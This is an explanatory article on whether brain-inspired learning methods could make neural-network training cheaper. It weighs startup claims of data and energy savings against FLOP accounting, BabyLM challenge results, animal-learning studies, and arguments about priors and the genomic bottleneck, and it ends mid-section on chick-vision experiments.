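# Can learning mechanisms from biology make neural-network training much cheaper?

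## What is being claimed, and what would make training cheaper?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that corrects them a little at a time using examples. For the largest language models, the examples include a good part of the internet, and training runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

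People and animals also learn by changing connections, the synapses between their nerve cells, and they seem to need far fewer examples. Neuroscientists do not know in detail how this learning works. If someone found out, and the relevant part could run on a computer, training might become ten times cheaper, a thousand times cheaper or, in the boldest versions of the claim, a million times cheaper. Since late 2025, investors and philanthropists have committed more than $2.5 billion to groups pursuing some form of this idea.

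### The claims and their sizes

Flapping Airplanes is a San Francisco laboratory that the brothers Ben and Asher Spector started with Aidan Smith in late 2025. It raised a $180 million seed round in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than today's models. Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The estimate compares people with current models on data alone, so it doesn't cover computation or energy, or show how much any new method has improved training.

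Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gets a ratio of this size by dividing the number of tokens a model trains on by the number a person takes in while growing up. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens, 500,000 at a hundred trillion, and a million at two hundred trillion, so whether it reaches the top of the company's range depends on the model.

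The same founders have used other numbers. The Mainstream's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M to rethink how AI models learn* describes an interview in which Asher Spector talked about what a model 1,000 times more data-efficient could do, such as adapt to a new field from a few examples. He was speaking hypothetically and gave no date or method. In the conversation that TBPN's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) is based on, Smith said current models are thousands of times worse than humans at learning new tasks, then considered what a million-fold improvement would allow. These figures are not interchangeable, but they need not conflict, because comparing how models and humans learn one new task is different from comparing how they learn everything from birth.

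In January the founders also promised to release research artifacts soon. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October the company had raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation and still had no product on sale. By then it was pitching reductions in computing power as well as data. The article described only one piece of work in any detail, a replacement for the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. Asher Spector said that even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable. That is probably true, but the work is ordinary software engineering and doesn't draw on how the brain learns.

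A second company, Core Automation, has a more modest goal, also about data. Its founder Jerry Tworek, formerly a senior researcher at OpenAI, wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. At the time of The Decoder's report, he was still looking for the $500 million to $1 billion he hoped to spend on this.

The largest long-term commitment comes from the Astera Institute, a philanthropic research organisation. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Two months later its co-founder McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion across the coming decade for brain-inspired artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He did not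 specify whether the second sum includes the first. Astera does not estimate how much cheaper training would become. McCaleb argues that machines still require massive datasets for tasks that people learn from a handful of examples. Astera's *Neuro-AI* adds that the brain achieves cognition on the power of a lightbulb, and notes that the team is under no pressure to publish. The closest thing to a result in McCaleb's announcement is a system George built at his earlier company, Vicarious, which is a real precedent but only for a narrow visual task. It broke text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, with what McCaleb calls human-like data efficiency.

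Flourish, which Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded in 2025, mainly aims to reduce energy use. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of its $500 million funding round, according to a Wired report of 4 June 2026 summarized in SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain, and it hopes to cut that use by more than a factor of ten. Value the Markets' *Flourish Lands $500 Million to Revolutionize AI with Neuroscience Research* gives the target as 20 to 50 watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 30-fold figure seems to compare the power draw of one chip with that of one brain. That comparison would not show how much either learns per unit of energy. Flourish is also working on a memory system that should reduce the data needed for training,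 but SiliconANGLE gives no figure for the reduction.

Reardon plans to study connectomes, detailed maps of the connections between nerve cells, and to turn what he finds into new algorithms rather than new chips. The company expects a breakthrough within five years. Before the funding round closed, The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reported that the company had shown no working model, benchmark or product.

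None of these announcements and press reports contains a measured saving from a method of the group's own. Instead, the groups offer the brain as an existence proof. The founders of Flapping Airplanes treat it as evidence that learning algorithms other than today's exist, but they don't mean to copy it closely, hence the name. In Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, one of their investors makes the same inference from the fact that humans learn language and reasoning from a small fraction of the data that models use. This is fair evidence that learning can require less data, but not that it can require less computation, because a person who reads little might still do an enormous amount of computation on each sentence. The claim about computation needs separate support. A few people do make it, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a single gaming graphics card could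 train a human-level system.

### How a network learns now

The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. Loss functions and gradient descent are both part of the standard way to train a neural network.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer's numbers are the network's output, which in a language model is a probability for every token that might come next.

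A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output was. A weight's gradient is how quickly the loss would change as that weight increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples, often millions of times.

The hard part is finding the gradients. A weight deep inside the network affects the output only through the layers after it, and working out how much it contributed to the error is called credit assignment. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in a single backward pass through the layers. Estimating them by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a trillion runs for each update in a network with a trillion weights.

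A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights w1 and w2 lead from the input to the hidden units, and v1 and v2 lead from the hidden units to the output. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 2. With w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, the hidden units take the values 1 and 2. With v1 = 3 and v2 = −1, the output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The error, output minus correct answer, is −1. The loss, taken here as half the square of the error, is 0.5.

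The backward sweep computes the gradients, starting with the weights next to the output. Each of their gradients is the error times the value of the hidden unit that the weight carries: −1 × 1 = −1 for v1 and −1 × 2 = −2 for v2. The hidden units have no target values, so backpropagation computes an error signal for each one by multiplying the output error by the weight connecting that unit to the output. The signal is −1 × 3 = −3 for the first hidden unit, which means it should have been more active, and −1 × −1 = +1 for the second, which means it should have been less active. Multiplying these signals by the input, 2, gives gradients of −6 for w1 and +2 for w2.

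Gradient descent then subtracts a small fraction of each gradient from its weight. With a fraction of 0.01, the weights change as follows.

| Weight | Old value | Gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.50 | −6 | 0.56 |
| w2 | 1.00 | +2 | 0.98 |
| v1 | 3.00 | −1 | 3.01 |
| v2 | −1.00 | −2 | −0.98 |

With the same input, the network now produces about 1.45 instead of 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.15.

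To correct w1, the procedure needed the value of v1, which is a weight on another connection, and the error at the network's output. It is not obvious how a synapse would obtain either. This is the main reason many neuroscientists doubt that the brain runs backpropagation in its textbook form. It is also why some researchers look for local learning rules, which change a connection using only information available at that connection, sometimes with a signal broadcast to all connections. Whether such a rule would also make training cheaper depends on where the cost of training comes from.

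### Six operations per weight per token

The usual unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A learner is more compute-efficient if it needs less computation to reach a given level of performance.

The small network shows where the standard estimate of training compute, about 6 FLOP per weight per example, comes from. On the forward pass, each weight requires one multiplication (weight times incoming value) and one addition (into the unit's sum), which is 2 FLOP. Passing the errors back requires another 2, to multiply an error signal by the weight and add the product to the total for the unit below. Computing the weight's gradient requires 2 more, to multiply the error by the incoming value and add the product to the running total over the examples. The small network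 skips a few of these additions because it has only one output and one example, but a large network performs nearly all of them.

Training therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Updating the weights adds little computation, because it happens once per batch, and a batch may hold millions of tokens. The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which can become substantial in long texts. For networks that use only some of their weights for each token, one counts only the active weights.

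For example, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 17 days.

According to the formula, a new method could also save compute by using fewer tokens, fewer active parameters, or fewer than six operations per active parameter per token. Different brain-inspired proposals try to reduce different terms, and reducing one can easily increase another.

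The electricity used in a training run is the number of operations times the energy each one takes on the hardware, including the energy for moving numbers between memory and processor, plus overheads such as cooling. A better chip can therefore halve the energy without reducing the number of operations. Power draw alone is a poor guide to energy use, because energy is power multiplied by time. A 700-watt chip that finishes a job in an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, while a 50-watt device that takes twenty hours to do the same job uses 1 kilowatt-hour. We would also need to know the device's speed to work out how much energy Flourish's wattage target would save in training.

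### When less data makes a cheaper run

Two numbers convert a claim about data into a claim about computation. The data multiplier, k, is how many times less distinct data a new method needs for the same result. The per-sample computation multiplier, m, is how many times more computation the method uses on each distinct piece of data. The new run then uses m/k times as much computation as the old one, so the net saving is a factor of k/m. If m is larger than k, the net saving is below one and the new run uses more computation than the old one.

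Several things can raise m. The learner may go over the training data many times. Each full pass is called an epoch, and twenty epochs take twenty times as much work per token as one. The network may be larger, so each token passes through more weights. Or the method may do extra work for each example, such as generating variations of it and training on those.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 1 trillion tokens once, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A new method reaches the same performance from 10 billion tokens, so k is 100. If it uses a network of the same size and goes through the data 20 times, m is 20. Training then takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, one fifth of what the ordinary model needs.

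Now suppose the method gets its hundredfold advantage only with a network ten times larger and 40 passes over the data. Then m is 400, and the run takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times as much as the ordinary one. But k is still 100, so a headline about the data would be the same in both cases.

The second case is plausible. TBPN reports that Smith suspects data-efficient models may be larger than today's, and that he cites the brain, which he thinks uses more computation per token than current models do. He was talking about running a finished model, but a larger network also needs more computation for every training token. On this view, the company's estimate of 100,000 to 1,000,000 is a possible value for k, and m is probably well above one, though nobody has yet given a figure for it.

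A method with k/m below one could still be useful. David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia, another backer of Flapping Airplanes, argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that data is now the bottleneck to further scaling, because there is only one internet and the laboratories have used it up. If he is right, a laboratory with computation to spare would gladly use four times the FLOP to need a hundredth of the text. The same holds in robotics, scientific discovery and trading, which the founders name as fields where data is scarce and where buying more chips will not produce more recordings of a rare event.

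## How much more data do machines need than people and animals?

### Counting words

Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) multiply that by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million words, and round up to 100 million. At three quarters of a word per token, a child has heard at most about 133 million tokens by age twelve.

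Recent open language models train on trillions of tokens: about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These figures come from an essay arguing that most comparisons between people and machines are unfair, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dividing these token counts by 133 million gives ratios from about 110,000 to 300,000. The essay puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, which is too low for its own figures.

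Flapping Airplanes' range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 is therefore reasonable when data is counted in words, though these models fall in its lower part. The ratio reaches the top of the range only if the child hears less speech. For a child who hears only 24 million words by age 12, the 40-trillion-token corpus gives a ratio of 1.25 million.

The ratio is harder to interpret as a measure of learning ability. Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 15,000 times a child's input. The ratio rose twentyfold in the two years to Llama 4 because developers chose to train on more text, so the increase is not evidence of how well models or children learn. The model can also answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in several languages, which the 13-year-old can't do. Because they reach such different levels of performance, the ratio gives neither their relative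 sample efficiency nor a value for the data multiplier, k.

### Counting the senses

A child also sees, hears and touches things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2024 lecture at Harvard that a four-year-old has already taken in far more data than a language model. The LessWrong essay reproduces his calculation. Two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second for 16,000 waking hours, deliver about 1,150 terabytes. A language model's ten trillion training tokens, at 2 bytes each, come to 20 terabytes. By this calculation, the child has taken in 57 times as much data as the model by age four, and about 170 times as much by age 12.

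The essay then corrects three of LeCun's inputs. The largest correction uses a 2006 study by Koch and colleagues, who measured how much information the output cells of guinea-pig retinas transmit when shown natural scenes and estimated that a whole human retina transmits about 10 megabits per second. With a million fibres per eye, that is 10 bits per second per fibre, one eighth of LeCun's figure. Second, the essay counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because the two eyes see mostly the same things. Third, text corpora have grown since LeCun's lecture.

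| | LeCun's figures, extended to age 12 | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 1 million, plus 20% for the second eye |
| Information per fibre | 80 bits per second | 10 bits per second |
| Visual input by age 12 | about 3,450 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| Size of the corpus | 20 terabytes (16 bits per token) | 20 terabytes (4 bits per token) |
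| Visual input divided by text | about 170 | about 15 |

The corrected column uses 4 bits per token because English text carries only about one bit of new information per letter, and a token is about four letters long. Using the storage size of 16 bits per token instead would reduce the ratio from 15 to about 4.

Even the figure of 15 probably overstates how much information the child receives. One bit per letter counts only what a good predictor couldn't guess from the context, and the retina filters out much less of what is predictable. A child who looks around the same kitchen every morning receives nearly the same images again, and the 300 terabytes include all of them. The essay acknowledges this and concludes only that the two totals are roughly within a factor of ten. Counting at an earlier stage would give a far larger number. A commenter on the essay cites a 2024 paper that estimates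 the sensory organs take in a billion bits per second, a hundred times the output of one retina.

On this accounting, the 100,000-fold gap in words disappears or slightly reverses when measured in information. Byrnes replied that this overstates how much sensory data contributes to intelligence. By his rough estimate, which he says he didn't check, more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. Yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. If the quantity of sensory data explained human intelligence, losing nearly all of it should severely impair people. He adds that a fair table would include blind and deafblind people, and that a comparison with sighted people should count the images frontier models train on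 as well as the text.

How much this proves depends on how much information the other senses carry. The two sides' guesses differ by a factor of about a hundred, and nobody in the exchange offers a measurement. The essay guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position together might carry as much information as vision, in which case a blind child still takes in about 15 times the information in a text corpus. If vision makes up 99% of the total, as Byrnes guesses, a blind child takes in only about a seventh of what the corpus contains.

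Byrnes's observation is still good evidence that a child doesn't need hundreds of terabytes of vision to learn to speak and reason. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) similarly notes that blind children learn language largely without trouble. Byrnes's case is weaker for people who are deaf and blind from birth, because they are few and many need intensive teaching to acquire language at all.

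The senses may still matter for learning. A blind child handles objects, moves through rooms and talks to people who answer. Touch and sight provide much of the same information about the world, so one may be able to substitute for the other, and a little well-chosen data may teach a child more than a lot of repetitive data. But blind children hear about as many words as sighted children, so the gap in language data between children and language models is about the same for both groups. Visual input therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, though sensory experience of some kind may still be part of it.

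### Training models on a child's share of words

Researchers can get around the problem of unequal outcomes by giving a model the same number of words as a child and seeing what it learns. In BabyLM, an annual contest that linguists and computer scientists have run since 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track.

Warstadt and colleagues report that the first round drew 162 models from 31 teams. A little over half of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, much of it film subtitles, and about 40% came from sources intended or suitable for children. Only about 5% was speech addressed to children, because fewer than 10 million words of it have been transcribed.

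The main test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A second test, GLUE, covers language understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A third, MSGS, gives the model examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then checks which rule it learned. MSGS scores run from −1 to 1. The organisers also tested Llama 2 the same way.

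| Model | Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT (winner, smaller track) | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| OPT-125M (best baseline) | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
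| OPT-125M (best baseline, smaller track) | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, is trained to fill in blanked-out words, and each of its layers receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. It beat Llama 2 overall after training on one fifteen-thousandth as much text. The best BLiMP scores were only about three points below human performance.

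This comparison doesn't establish a data multiplier of 15,000. Most of ELC-BERT's lead comes from MSGS, which counts for a fifth of the total score. On GLUE it trails Llama 2, even though the organisers gave the small models extra training on each GLUE task and gave Llama 2 only examples in its prompt. The organisers also removed test items containing words that were rare in the small corpus. Llama 2 probably learned subject-verb agreement long before the end of its two trillion tokens, and the rest of its training went into other things that these tests hardly measure.

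Comparing the small models with one another is more informative. ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words did better than the baseline trained on 100 million on every measure except the supplement, where it was one point behind. That suggests ELC-BERT needs about a tenth as much data to match the baseline on these tests, though the organisers say they had not tuned the baseline carefully. But ELC-BERT went through its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, while the baseline went through its 100 million 20 times, so ELC-BERT processed about ten times as many words in total.

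Most other ideas did less well. Thirteen teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easier material first, roughly as parents and schools do, but it produced no consistent improvement. Changes to the network's architecture helped most, followed by changes to the training objective and to how the text was split.

The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, learned both by filling in blanks and by predicting the next word. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that it scored within 2.5 points of people on grammar. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about objects, people and places, the models scored near chance. Entries that used more computation also tended to score higher. This worried the organisers, because they wanted to reward better learning and no child hears each sentence hundreds of times.

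In 2025 the BabyLM organizers capped total exposure at a billion words, which allows ten passes over the full corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models still matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the BLiMP grammar test, so hundreds of repetitions are not essential for learning grammar. In the two text-only tracks, the link between computation and scores largely disappeared.

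Results improved only slightly on the previous winner. In the 100-million-word track, a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts blanked out, won on language tasks with an average of 58.4. This was below the 63.0 scored by GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new cap as a baseline. In the 10-million-word track, a model whose training concentrated on the words it predicted least well scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline.

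The 2025 round also exposed two weaknesses relevant to claims about human-like learning. Askari and colleagues found that small models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising conversational norms, such as giving as much information as the listener needs. The organisers also tried to test models by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, without further training, but gave up because the models couldn't learn that way. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits needed for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Flapping Airplanes hopes to improve this ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, which for now seems to require more language than a child hears.

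Adding images to text hasn't made up the difference. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, ended the separate track for models that learn from pictures and text, partly because it attracted few entries and partly because none had beaten the organisers' baselines. This is weak support for Byrnes, since a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for looking around a room, and the models may have been bad at using the pictures. The organisers also folded the track in which a larger model gave the learner feedback into the rest of the competition, because its entries did no better than plain text training. The 2026 rules kept the limits on data and exposure, and added a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words.

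Grammar is still these models' strong point in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests, which now include everyday physical reasoning and comparisons with people on reading times and the order in which words are learned. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a network of 12 million parameters that scored 71.2 on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size scored 65.2. The smaller network's overall score was lower, at 35.4 against 37.4. In the 100-million-word track, a model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the highest score on the world-knowledge test when the paper came out, but that score was 59.5, and guessing gives 50. A separate contest for Chinese drew 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the two highest-ranked systems fill in blanks, as ELC-BERT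 does.

With existing methods, the number of words a child encounters is nearly enough for a model to learn English grammar, at least as measured by BLiMP. It is far from enough for learning about the world, and no one can yet say how many times more text models need for that, because no model trained on so little text has reached the human level.

### Fast and slow learning in animals

Animals learn without text, so measuring their learning requires a different unit. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, uses the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He estimates how many bits an animal must acquire to perform a task, then compares that with how many rewarded or punished experiences the animal needs to learn it.

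| Task | Information learned | Experiences needed |
|---|---|---|
| A rat or mouse learns to fear a signal that came with a shock | 1 bit | 1 |
| A mouse learns the route to a reward in a labyrinth | 9 bits | about 10 |
| A cat learns to escape from a puzzle box | about 8 bits | 5 to 20 |
| A mouse learns to turn a wheel left or right to match a picture | less than 1 bit | about 10,000 |
| A rat learns to tap twice, 700 milliseconds apart | 0.55 bits | about 14,000 |
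| A person becomes a professional golfer | 11 bits | about 180,000 shots |

The first three tasks yield around one bit per experience, and the last three yield less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Meister says the figures are rough, but an error of a factor of two hardly matters when they span four orders of magnitude. Neither the intelligence of the species nor the complexity of the task explains the difference, since mice appear at both ends of the range and the labyrinth requires far more information than the wheel.

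Meister's explanation is that animals come prepared to learn some things and not others. Mice evolved to find food and avoid danger, but not to turn a wheel to match a picture. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* likewise attributes animals' ability to learn from little data to circuits that evolution has encoded in the genome.

This range makes it hard to give one number for how efficiently animals learn. A rat learning from a single shock is at the top of the range. The wheel task is at the bottom, yet a program with a single artificial neuron could learn its rule from a handful of examples if it received the picture's position as a number. The mouse has to work out for itself that the position is what matters. Meister's survey includes no artificial learners, so it can't measure the gap between animals and machines, but it shows that the choice of task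 alone could shift any such measurement by a factor of 10,000.

Games allow a more direct comparison, since people and programs can play the same one. AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human play from about 18 years of games. It then played about 13,300 years of games against copies of itself, according to the LessWrong essay. A person can become competitive in well under a year, but that is a lower standard than Grandmaster, and the person starts out knowing what a map and an army are.

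A culture of nerve cells in a dish has no such knowledge. Khajehnejad and colleagues, in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (2024), compared how well cultures of human and mouse neurons and three standard algorithms played a simplified version of the video game Pong. The algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to earn more reward. The cultures grew on a grid of electrodes that signalled the ball's position, and their electrical activity moved the paddle. They received a predictable pulse after a hit and random stimulation after a miss. Over the same 20 minutes of play, the cultures typically kept the ball going longer than the algorithms did. The human cells improved the most between the first five minutes and the remaining fifteen.

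An algorithm that sees the whole screen has to find the ball among thousands of pixels, whereas the electrodes give a culture the ball's position directly. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, the researchers also ran versions of the algorithms that received only the positions of the ball and paddle, and the cultures still generally outperformed them. In an earlier experiment with the same system, cultures that received no feedback about hits and misses did not improve, which suggests that the feedback drove the learning.

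Twenty minutes is very little training for these algorithms, which usually train on millions of frames and were not designed to learn from little data. With their usual amount of training, they play Pong very well. The cultures' rallies stayed short, and there is no evidence that more practice would make them good players. Several of the researchers also work for Cortical Labs, the company that developed the system. The experiment is reasonable evidence that living neurons begin to improve sooner than three common algorithms, but it does not show how much data either would need to reach the same high standard.

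## How much of the difference comes from what a learner already knows?

Meister's mice learned a labyrinth far faster than a wheel task because evolution had prepared them for labyrinths. A learner's prior is what it assumes or knows before it sees the data for a task. A good prior can replace an enormous amount of data, so needing much less data than another learner is not by itself evidence of a better way of learning.

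### Three mushrooms

Suppose the mushrooms on an island differ only in whether they have a red cap, spots, a ring and a smell, which makes 16 kinds. Each kind is either poisonous or safe, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them. Ann and Ben see the same three laboratory results. A mushroom with a red cap, spots and a ring is poisonous. One with only spots is safe, and so is one with only a ring.

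Ann has a flat prior, so she considers all 65,536 possibilities equally likely. The results rule out seven eighths of them and leave 8,192. Any kind she hasn't seen tested is poisonous in exactly half of those, so she still puts its chance of being poisonous at 50%. She has to see all 16 kinds tested before she knows which are safe.

Ben knows from other islands that a single feature usually marks the poisonous kinds. He gives each of the four single-feature rules a probability of 22.5% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all 65,536 possibilities. The results contradict the rules for spots, ring and smell, but fit the rule that red caps are poisonous. Of the 10% spread over all the possibilities, only 1.25% belongs to those that fit the results. Ben uses Bayes' rule to divide each remaining probability by their total, which gives the red-cap rule 22.5 / (22.5 + 1.25), or about 95%.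 If he finds another red mushroom, he can be 97% sure it is poisonous.

Ann and Ben both reason perfectly, so the whole difference comes from their priors. With 20 features there would be about a million kinds. Ann would need to test every one, while Ben would need only about five well-chosen tests. That ratio of about 200,000 is close to the ratio between the number of words a language model is trained on and the number a child hears. No real network starts with as little prior knowledge as Ann, because its structure always favours some patterns over others. If poison on this island depends on a combination of features, Ben's prior will make him confidently wrong for a while.

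### Taking familiar cues away from people

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They then changed the game's appearance or controls while keeping its layout and goal the same, and 120 new people played each version.

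| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
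| Plain blocks, with decoys that hide which ones are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With every cue hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The average time of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

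To test whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, with a built-in bonus for exploring, on a smaller game with similar changes, because the full game was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable did not significantly affect the program's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so treats things that look alike the same way.

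The experiment shows that people depend heavily on prior knowledge, but the knowledge it removed accounts for only a small part of their advantage over the program. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. The unfamiliar pictures cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. Either this knowledge or a better learning algorithm could explain the remaining factor of 600. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

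Prior knowledge also misled people. In another small game, 30 players went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What fits in a genome

Some of this knowledge comes from a person's own experience. Infants have a rough notion of objects by two months, but they can't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. Evolution must supply the rest, and *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that for most animals it supplies nearly everything. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Even with an excellent learning algorithm, they would have too little time to gather the data needed to learn these skills. Different species of deer mice dig differently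 shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

However, the genome is too small to list every connection in a brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses. Naming the target of one synapse among 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, such as repeating a small circuit many times, rather than a list of every connection.

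Dwarkesh Podcast argues from the same limit that evolution is not the human equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the genome is at most about a thousandth of that size. On this view, evolution may have found good settings for learning, but people must still acquire the equivalent of trained weights during their lives.

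A small genome can't hold an encyclopedia of facts, but it could still encode a powerful prior. Ben's belief that one feature usually decides the outcome fits in a single sentence, and with 20 features it saved him a million tests. A short rule can replace a lot of data if it applies to almost everything the learner meets. Details such as English vocabulary or the layout of a city still have to come from experience.

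Zador suspects that the bottleneck even helps, because only general rules get through it, and these work in new situations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes attempts to copy this, in which a small "genome" network generates the weights of a much larger one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks built this way performed as well as directly trained networks on two small tasks, and their weights were far more compressible. That supports the idea that a short description can specify a working network. But a more compressible network doesn't necessarily learn from fewer examples, and finding the short description also takes training.

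### Networks that grow up like chicks

Newborn chicks allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can control everything they see. In an experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in the dark and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week they chose between that object and an unfamiliar one, and they recognised the familiar one from 11 viewing ranges they had never seen.

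Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. They moved a virtual animal around it and recorded 80,000 images from the animal's viewpoint. On these images they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, starting from random weights and with no built-in knowledge of objects or space. The networks learned to form similar internal representations of images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other. They then recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks or better, except for the smallest, which did worse than the others.

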